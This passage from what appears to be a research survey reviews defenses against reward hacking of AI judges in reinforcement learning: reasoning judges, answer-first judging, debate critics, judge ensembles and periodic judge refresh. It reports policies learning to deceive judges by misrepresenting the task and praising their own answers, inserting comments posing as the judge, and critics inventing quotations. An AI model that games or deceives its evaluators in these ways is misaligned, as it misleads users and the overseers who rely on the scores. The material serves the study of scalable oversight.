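Liu and colleagues trained pointwise reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then used them to train the same three policies that had exploited the judges without reasoning. The policies again reached nearly the maximum score from the training judge, but this time the gold score rose too. It climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

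Liu and colleagues inspected about a hundred outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had learned to deceive. Throughout these outputs, it used the same strategy as the other policies trained against reasoning judges, which was to misrepresent the task or its rules and praise its own answer instead of doing what the user asked. The gold judge's instructions already told it to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. The researchers tried several more specific warnings, but these didn't help.

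The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored 89.6%, and the one trained against the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge scored 90.8%. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the pointwise-trained policy scored only 39.1%, but the pairwise-trained one scored 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%. Without the style correction included in these scores, the pairwise-trained policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on the harder prompts, higher than any other model in the comparison.

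The pairwise result especially weakens the idea that a rival answer protects the judge. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had invented as the user's own. An honest rival answer doesn't meet those requirements, so the comparison makes it look worse.

Judged only by their scores from the gold judge and on an independent benchmark, these runs would have looked like a success. With reasoning, the gold score didn't fall, which is the usual warning sign, but for the Llama policies this was largely because they had found tricks that fooled the gold judge too. The sudden acceleration in gains late in training is consistent with the discovery of such a trick, though the slower gains before it may have been real improvement. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models.

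**Learning from the gold judge's reasoning.** The reasoning judges had learned in two stages. They first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching the gold judge's score:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

The divisor, 81, is the largest possible squared error on a scale of 0 to 9. A judge that was off by three points would get 1 − 9/81 = 0.89, and an invalid score got −1. The second stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

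Liu and colleagues then trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, without distillation. At 4 billion parameters, the judge's agreement with the gold judge on the test set was 85.10, close to the distilled judge's 85.94. At 8 billion, it was 85.99, compared with 89.34 for the distilled judge. But policies trained against either undistilled judge exploited it, and their gold scores stayed low, much like those of policies trained against judges that don't reason.

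Distillation probably taught the judges how the gold judge checks an answer, not only which scores it gives to ordinary ones. A distilled judge would then catch and miss many of the same tricks as the gold judge. This would explain why the gold score didn't collapse and why the tricks that remained worked on the gold judge.

**How much reasoning the judge needs.** The gold judge can reason at low, medium or high effort. Liu and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter judge from each setting.

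| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Agreement with gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies exploited the low-effort judge most severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, but on average their gold scores were lower than those of policies trained against the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 165,000, which may partly explain its weakness.

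Size still matters for a judge that reasons. Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached higher peak gold scores and exploited the judge less severely than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their gold scores still declined as training continued. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter pairwise judge also reasoned, and the gold rating of the policy trained against it still fell late in training.

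### Making the judge answer first

A judge can reason at length and still be led by the answer it is judging. If it follows the faulty working in the coat example, it will reach £96 too. Zhou calls this anchoring, and tested whether a judge would resist it if it had to commit to its own answer first.

Zhou tested the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as a pointwise judge on the convincing wrong answers from the self-training experiment described earlier. Telling the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

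The sample had only 128 questions, so the 1.2% probably reflects a single wrong answer. But Zhou found nearly the same rate on all 1,319 test questions when the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer at all. That version accepted 97% of the correct answers. The false-positive rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge also fell sharply, to 3.5%, when it had to commit to its own answer first.

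Zhou argues that the judge's independence caused the improvement, but the procedure also changed in other ways. An exact match replaced a judgment about quality, and the judge may have had more tokens for reasoning. In a later experiment, it had 2,048 tokens to solve a problem on its own and 256 to score an answer it was shown. Longer reasoning could therefore explain some of the improvement.

**The independence bound.** If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, there is a limit to how often it can accept a wrong one. It accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

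false-positive rate = P(judge gives the same wrong answer) ≤ P(judge is wrong) = 1 − solving accuracy

where solving accuracy is measured on the problems the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The actual rate can be lower because two wrong answers often differ. The original judge's 71.9% was ten times the limit, so its verdicts must have depended on the answers it was shown.

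The bound also explains why the method resists training pressure. If the judge solves the problem before seeing the policy's answer, the policy's wording can't affect the judge's solution. Zhou repeated the self-training with this kind of reward, and across three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat. Zhou didn't train a policy against the version in which the judge commits to its own answer first but can still see the policy's answer. A policy might learn to influence the judge's answer in that version, and the bound would then no longer apply.

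The judge can be smaller than the policy. Zhou also used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy, and the judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. When the same judge only scored answers from Gemma policies that had learned to exploit their own verdicts, it accepted 62 to 64% of the wrong ones. But the policy trained with the Qwen judge had to answer without extended reasoning and was right only about a quarter of the time, so the judge was much better at the task despite being smaller.

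Answering first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. In Zhou's best-of-16 programming test, committing to a solution first reduced the gap between the judge's scores and the test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Rewarding a policy for matching the judge's answer holds back a policy that could surpass the judge, even if the judge solves most problems. The policy's best strategy is to predict the judge's answer, right or wrong. If the judge were 93% accurate, a policy that always matched it would earn full reward and be right 93% of the time, and it would lose reward by getting any of the other 7% right. Judges that only evaluate answers don't impose this limit. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved only about 67% of their held-out problems,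 yet the policy trained on its ordinary verdicts reached almost 73%.

The method also needs a definite answer to match. Two correct programs can have different code, and two good essays can have almost nothing in common, so the judge must go back to judging which response looks better. Arena-Hard's instructions for its harder prompts already require the judge to write its own answer before evaluating the others, and GPT-4.1 was following those instructions when it gave the pairwise-trained Llama policy 86.2%. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a grading rubric or executable tests instead of an answer, but leaves this to future work.

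### Adding a critic

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, trains AI systems to compete in front of a judge. It is meant for cases where the policy is better at the task than its judge. The hope is that a judge who can't find an error alone can still recognize it when a capable opponent points it out.

Kenton and colleagues trained one policy to play both roles in a debate. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a math problem, and as the critic, it wrote a short objection to that solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge stayed fixed throughout, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. After training, a developer would use only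 the solver's first answer.

They compared this with training on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training directly on the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.747 | 4 |
| Answer key | 0.773 | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More usefully, after accuracy peaked, the critic kept it near that level and kept the judge's verdicts about as well correlated with the truth, whereas with the judge alone accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Stable accuracy matters when there is no answer key, because the developer can't tell when to stop training.

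Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy didn't learn to insert these comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

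The comparison isn't entirely even, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could by itself delay exploitation. It doesn't obviously explain debate's higher peak, but that difference is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate had the better peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

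**A still weaker judge.** Another experiment used a judge with its hidden reasoning switched off and its written response limited to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with a critic alone. The solver's reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

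The arguments were often poor. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Solvers responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because the aim is to improve the solver's first answer, but they don't want the critic to win by fooling the judge.

**Critics exploit judges too.** In early runs with no limit on the length of objections, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate. The judge's preference for length led it to side with the critic against correct solutions, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, although critics with 150 words were more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that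 players trained through debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on votes against the solver. Late in training, it rarely conceded and behaved like a critic instructed to argue against every solution. Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict would remove the conflict between prompt and reward, but this requires an answer key, and in a separate test the critic learned the task slowly.

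Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work that trained a policy with 30 billion parameters against a weaker judge with 8 billion. The solver became more accurate, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this project, unlike theirs, used easier problems, which its policy could mostly solve before training, and limited how long the policy could reason. A judge that rejects good answers can evidently still help a solver improve, provided that it remains more likely to accept better answers than worse ones despite the critic's objections.

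*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics without training any of the models. It paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and compared debate with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. In three pairings, the critic reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from a single objection, and further exchanges added almost nothing.

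The other two pairings showed no significant benefit. One of them had the study's only small judge, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters, which graded answers from a 35-billion-parameter model. In both pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less often after seeing a critique, and tended to summarize its objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to show whether the judge's size was the reason. Elasky and colleagues recommend relying on a critic only after checking that it identifies wrong answers better than the judge does and that the judge verifies what it says.

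## Judge ensembles

A judge ensemble combines the verdicts of several judges into one reward. The judges can be copies of one model trained with different random seeds, models from different developers, or successive versions of one judge. The argument for ensembles is that judges make different mistakes, and that a policy can't exploit all those mistakes at once because an answer that one judge overrates will get an ordinary score from the others. If both premises are true, the combined reward should be harder to exploit than any single judge.

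The first premise is only partly true of the judges researchers have tested, and the second is false whenever one trick works on every judge in the ensemble. All the training experiments below used pointwise judges.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several judges' scores into one reward:

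mean: reward = average score

worst case: reward = lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: reward = average score − λ · variance of the scores

The variance measures how much the judges disagree about an answer, and λ sets how heavily the rule penalizes disagreement. Each of the three rules can favor a different answer. In this example, λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
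|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.75 |

The mean picks A, the worst case picks B, and the uncertainty-weighted rule picks C. If A is padded and only the third judge gave it a low score for that, the mean rewards exploitation and the other two rules prevent it. But if A is excellent and the third judge scored it too low, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules discard the best answer.

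The worst-case rule also needs the reward models' scores to share a common zero. Only the differences between a reward model's scores for one prompt matter, so two equally good reward models can score the same answers at quite different levels. The lowest score would then usually come from whichever model happens to score low. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

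### Five copies of one judge

Coste and colleagues reported the first strong evidence that ensembles help language model training. They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, and small judges with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five judges of the same size that were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. The gold judge labeled the training pairs, and in most experiments the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

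They applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and PPO for 3,000 steps. Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter judges, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single judge by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. For noisy labels, the table shows how often the gold judge scored the ensemble's answer above a single judge's, where 50% would mean no gain.

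| Size of each judge | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted | PPO, uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

The gain from ensembling did not shrink as the judges got larger, although the PPO runs with the largest judges lasted twice as long as the others. Four or five members were enough to get most of the gain.

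With noisy labels, best-of-n overoptimized when the judges' scores were averaged, but not when they were combined using either of the two cautious rules. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. A single judge needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Disagreement among the judges suggests why. When PPO maximized the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the five judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training, compared with only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. The policy trained on the mean apparently drifted toward answers that some of the judges overrated.

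However, this experiment suits ensembles unusually well. Random label flips don't favor any kind of answer, so they can't teach all five judges to prefer lists or long answers. Much of the error the flips cause probably varies from judge to judge, and averaging removes that kind of error. Human labels also contain consistent biases, which every judge trained on them can learn.

### Why different pretraining helps

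Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on real preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times as a judge, which gave 25 judges per size. Two of the tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

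The 25 judges had nearly the same static accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these judges each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't.

Judges with the same pretraining also overrate the same answers. When one 3-billion-parameter judge picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the chosen summary was 2.21 points above its average. The gain was 89% as large when scored by judges fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 76% as large when scored by judges with different pretraining. Some of that difference is presumably due to errors the judges inherited from their shared pretrained model. An ensemble of judges fine-tuned from that model can't average those errors out.

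Ensembles of five judges with different pretraining did better than ensembles whose judges differed only in fine-tuning, and both usually beat single judges. The difference was largest under strong optimization. On the assistant task with 220-million-parameter judges, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, which let the policy move further from its starting point. A larger T5 reward model served as the gold judge.

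| Training judge | Gold score, penalty 0.05 | Gold score, penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five judges, same pretraining (mean) | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five judges, different pretraining (mean) | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The gold score fell in every case, but much less when the judges had different pretraining. The combination rule made little difference in this study. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. The advantage Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules may therefore depend on their random label noise.

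### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also found habits in the policies' writing that appeared after training against each member of the ensemble and against the ensemble itself. On the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. In a third task, which rewarded summaries of news articles for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Ensembles gave only small improvements on that task.

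Eisenstein and colleagues argue that members of an ensemble disagree mostly about borderline cases. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same direction. For example, a slight preference for longer summaries in the data can lead every judge to overrate very long ones. The judges then disagree little where they are most wrong, so penalizing disagreement gives no protection.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in mathematical terms. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

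variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of J judges whose errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0, five judges count as five. With ρ = 0.39, nine judges count as about 2.2, and adding more judges cannot raise the count above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli (2026) measured that correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine large models from seven developers on evaluation alone, without any training. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

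Judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares. Suppose every judge adds 2 points to any answer that contains a list. The scores are exactly what they would be if lists really made answers 2 points better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key or a human check.

In a best-of-32 test on GSM8K, averaging five judges still helped a little. The policy had 360 million parameters, and only about 3% of its attempts were correct. The five-judge mean selected a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), although 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 attempts. No other combination rule clearly beat the mean, including two that used estimates of how the judges' errors were related.

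### Three model families that must all agree

Judges from different developers should make more varied errors than copies of one model. Zhou tested a strict ensemble of such judges on the convincing wrong answers from the self-training experiment described earlier, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy trained on its own verdicts. The ensemble accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all did, which is the worst-case rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts. The judges were not given the correct answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each accepted.

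| Judge | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three, if their errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |
| All three, observed | 43.8% | 55.2% |

If the errors were independent, the chance that all three judges accept a wrong answer would be the product of their separate rates. After training that is

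0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.472

or about 497 of the roughly 1,050 wrong answers. The three judges actually accepted 581. The excess of 84 shows that their errors were correlated, but most of the problem lies elsewhere. Each judge had become so easy to fool that even three independent judges with the same error rates would have passed nearly half of the wrong answers.

Correlation between the judges had a larger effect before training, when the ensemble accepted almost twice as many wrong answers as independent judges would have. The two extra judges helped little before or after training. After training, the Llama judge alone accepted 56.8% of the wrong answers, and requiring the other two to agree lowered that rate by less than two percentage points. These figures come from the mildest of three training runs, and the average over all three was 65%.

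Zhou found the same kind of overlap in programming, without training the policy against any judge. Two Qwen judges, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

A developer might hope to fix this with a better rule, such as a majority vote or a weighted one. Zhou proves that a broad class of rules can't reject errors that every judge finds plausible. The proof makes three assumptions:

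- Every wrong answer has a level of plausibility, s, and each judge's chance of accepting it, qᵢ(s), never falls as s rises.
- Once s is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent of one another.
- The combination rule is monotone, meaning that changing one judge's verdict from reject to accept can never turn the ensemble's verdict from accept to reject. It also accepts any answer that all the judges accept.

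Under these assumptions, the ensemble's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more plausible. That chance is at least the product of the qᵢ(s), which is the chance that all the judges accept, so it approaches 1 as the qᵢ(s) do. If three judges would each accept a very plausible error 95% of the time, the ensemble accepts it at least 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. Training that makes a policy's errors more plausible therefore can't lower the false-positive rate of any monotone rule, and will usually raise it.

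The uncertainty-weighted rule isn't monotone, because one judge's higher score can increase the variance enough to lower the reward. The lower bound still applies to this rule, because when all the judges give the same high score, the variance is zero and the answer gets full reward. A rule could avoid the bound only by rejecting some answers that every judge accepts, and it would then reject many correct answers too.

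The first assumption, that all the judges respond to one common scale of plausibility, is the most questionable. It fails if one judge checks something the others don't, such as by running the program or solving the problem before seeing the answer. That judge may reject an error however plausible it looks. The theorem is best read as a reason to add a judge that works differently, since adding more of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The second assumption is less of a concern, because any further correlation would make the strict ensemble accept even more wrong answers.

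### Training against a mixed panel

The policy in that test had trained against only one member of the ensemble. Zhou also used the strict three-family ensemble as the training reward, so the policy had to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs, and its accuracy did not change.

When the policy trained against the ensemble, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge that supplied none of the reward went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. When the policy trained on its own verdicts alone, the same judge's rate rose from 57% to 77%. The two comparisons used different numbers of questions, so the difference is only suggestive. It makes sense, though, because an ensemble rewards only the errors that every member accepts, and those are the errors an outside judge is most likely to accept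 too. If so, training against an ensemble also makes it less safe to rely on another model to check the result.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a mixed panel of small judges to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy on GSM8K with a method similar to GRPO. The judges were the policy itself, 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and SmolLM3 models, and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. Each judge read the problem and the solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the judges' average log-probability of answering yes.

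This rule gives a skeptical judge more weight than a plain average would. If three judges put the chance of "yes" at 90% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the plain average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four had put it at 29%. The panel still didn't prevent exploitation. The reward rose more smoothly than it did with the policy as its only judge, but late in training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the judges scored highly.

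One member of this panel was the policy itself, which changed throughout training, so the result doesn't show how four fixed outside judges would have done. But Zhou's three-family result makes it doubtful that such a panel would have prevented exploitation.

Showing the judge some correct answers helped more than adding three more judges. When Rentschler and Roberts returned to using the policy as the only judge and included the correct answer in 10% of its grading prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. This method requires some problems with known answers, which essays and advice don't have.

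Liu and colleagues suggest ensembles of judges or prompts as one possible defense against the deceptive answers their policies learned to write. Since those answers also fooled GPT-4.1, a panel of similar judges may well accept them too.

### Averaging the judges' parameters

Running five judges takes about five times the compute and memory of running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the judges' parameters instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings, and then average each parameter across them. The resulting model takes no more compute or memory to run than any one of the originals.

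Weight averaging works only if the reward models share their pretraining. Models pretrained separately can represent the same knowledge with quite different parameters, so averaging those parameters generally produces a useless model. Weight averaging therefore rules out differences in pretraining, the kind of variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

In a simplified model by Ramé and colleagues, each fine-tuning run learns to use a given feature with probability p. Averaging many judges' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that one run in five learns keeps 20% of its weight when scores are averaged and 4% when parameters are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight either way. Averaging parameters should therefore suppress accidental errors well but do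 nothing about a preference for length that all the judges share.

Their experiments on summarization fit this account. They used Google's PaLM models, whose sizes are unpublished, and the judges were smaller than the policy. A policy trained against a weight-averaged judge won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single judge. The evaluator was the larger model that had labeled the judges' training data, so the comparison can't reveal errors in those labels. Averaging the weights of two judges also guided training better than an ordinary ensemble of two, the only ensemble size they tested.

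Weight averaging delayed exploitation but did not prevent it, and the policy's scores from a separate reward model eventually fell. Averaging ten judges instead of six delayed the fall further but did not raise the peak score. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four judges, which were less accurate, added little.

In other ensembles, the members share most of one model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles of scoring layers on one model and ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. It cites an earlier comparison in which the adapters protected better against reward hacking. Because the members also share their pretraining, they probably share many of the errors that come from it.

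### Several small judges or one larger one

A developer with enough compute to run five small judges could usually run one larger judge instead. The results from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison at similar total size. Five judges of 220 million parameters each total 1.1 billion, 43% more than one judge of 770 million. Five of 770 million each total 3.85 billion, 28% more than one of 3 billion. Each ensemble in the table averages the scores of judges with different pretraining. For best-of-n, the table shows the win rate over the starting policy, and for reinforcement learning it shows the gold score at the best KL penalty tested.

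| Task and method | Five of 220 million | One of 770 million | Five of 770 million | One of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 72.1% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant, best-of-32 | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | −0.34 | 1.51 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Assistant, reinforcement learning | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The single 770-million-parameter judge beat an ensemble of five of the smallest judges in every row, by a wide margin on summaries. An ensemble of judges one size up won two rows and nearly tied with the single judge in the other two. Very small judges seem to share too many errors for averaging to make up for their size, but an ensemble of somewhat better judges can compete with a single larger one. The gold judge was trained on the same data as the small ones, so it may overrate all of these policies. A separate language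 model used as an evaluator found more reward hacking than the gold judge did.

The table leaves out pretraining. Coste and colleagues point out that a larger judge requires a larger pretrained model, while five copies of an existing one need only fine-tuning. Public models now come in many sizes, which weakens that argument for developers who can download a larger one. Ensembles of pairwise rankers also require many more comparisons, because each judge has to compare every pair of answers. Five rankers that compare every pair among eight answers make 140 comparisons per prompt, or 280 if each sees the answers in both orders.

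## Periodic judge refresh

Judge refresh means retraining or replacing the judge while the policy is being trained, using answers from the current policy. The argument for it is that a policy exploits its judge mostly by writing answers unlike those the judge was trained on. Training the judge on newly labeled answers from the current policy should correct the errors the policy has begun to exploit, and repeating this regularly should keep the judge accurate as the policy changes.

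This argument depends on three premises. The new labels must be correct, because a labeler who falls for a trick trains the judge to reward it. The labeled answers must include the policy's new tricks. The policy must be able to recover from what it learned under the old judge. Most experiments use a gold judge as the labeler, which makes the labels correct by definition, so they mainly test the other two premises.

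### Why a judge goes out of date

If a judge learned to prefer longer answers because the longer ones in its training data explained more, it will also reward padding once the policy's answers grow longer than those in that data. Labels on the padded answers would correct the judge, while even a million more labels on short answers would teach it the same rule.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point formally. Let θ₁ be the judge that best predicts people's preferences between the starting policy's answers, and θₜ the judge that does so for the current policy's answers. By definition,

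error of θ₁ on current answers ≥ error of θₜ on current answers

Training the judge on unlimited labels of the starting policy's answers would lead to θ₁, not θₜ. The two are the same if the judge can represent people's preferences exactly, but a small judge probably can't. With a limited set of these labels, even a judge that could represent the preferences exactly would learn little about answers the starting policy almost never writes.

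Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by retraining the judge on the old ones with different weights:

weight of a pair = [πₜ(w) · πₜ(l)] / [π₁(w) · π₁(l)]

Here w and l are the preferred and rejected answers, and π₁ and πₜ are their probabilities under the starting and current policies. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to write each answer, the pair counts 100 times as much. The method produced better policies than standard training did on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But its guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, since a few pairs can then dominate the judge's training. Reweighting also can't teach the judge about a trick that appears in none of the labeled answers.

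### One refresh cycle

Full refresh does collect new labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a cycle that works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. A labeler picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer adds the new comparisons to those from earlier rounds, or discards the old ones.
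4. A new judge trains on these comparisons, starting from the same pretrained model every time.
5. The developer uses the new judge alone as the reward, or combines it with earlier judges.
6. The developer chooses where the policy starts: its original checkpoint, its latest version, or a blend of versions.
7. The policy trains against the reward, and the cycle repeats.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, traces iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Bai and colleagues in 2022. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, used it because their judge was unreliable at high scores, where it had little training data. They restarted the policy from its original checkpoint in every round. The survey calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow, since people have to label new answers each time.

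### Four rounds with small judges

Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle with pointwise judges of 70 and 160 million parameters and a policy of 410 million. A gold judge with 7 billion parameters labeled the comparisons and measured quality. In each of the four rounds, they added 1,000 comparisons, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

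In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. The policy restarted from its original checkpoint each round, and by the fourth round the gold score stayed positive even at high KL. This held even when the judge trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so fresh answers helped without more data.

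**Which comparisons to keep.** Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A sample of 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from every round did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the advantage of pooling probably came from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. According to Gao and colleagues' findings, 1,000 comparisons is too few to train a good judge, so a developer who starts with 100,000 might gain much less from pooling. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a judge trained on 4,000 comparisons collected at the start, so it is unclear how much of the pooled judge's improvement depends on refreshing.

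With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores or parameters of all the judges so far was little better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, taking the average or the lowest of their scores helped much more, and by the fourth round both methods nearly matched pooling the comparisons.

Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was safest. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers. A better judge can't help much if the policy has stopped writing good answers. Blending the latest policy's parameters with those from the start of the round gave steady improvement, but it didn't match restarting and failed in runs that had badly overoptimized.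 The drawback of restarting is that the policy can't build on gains from earlier rounds.

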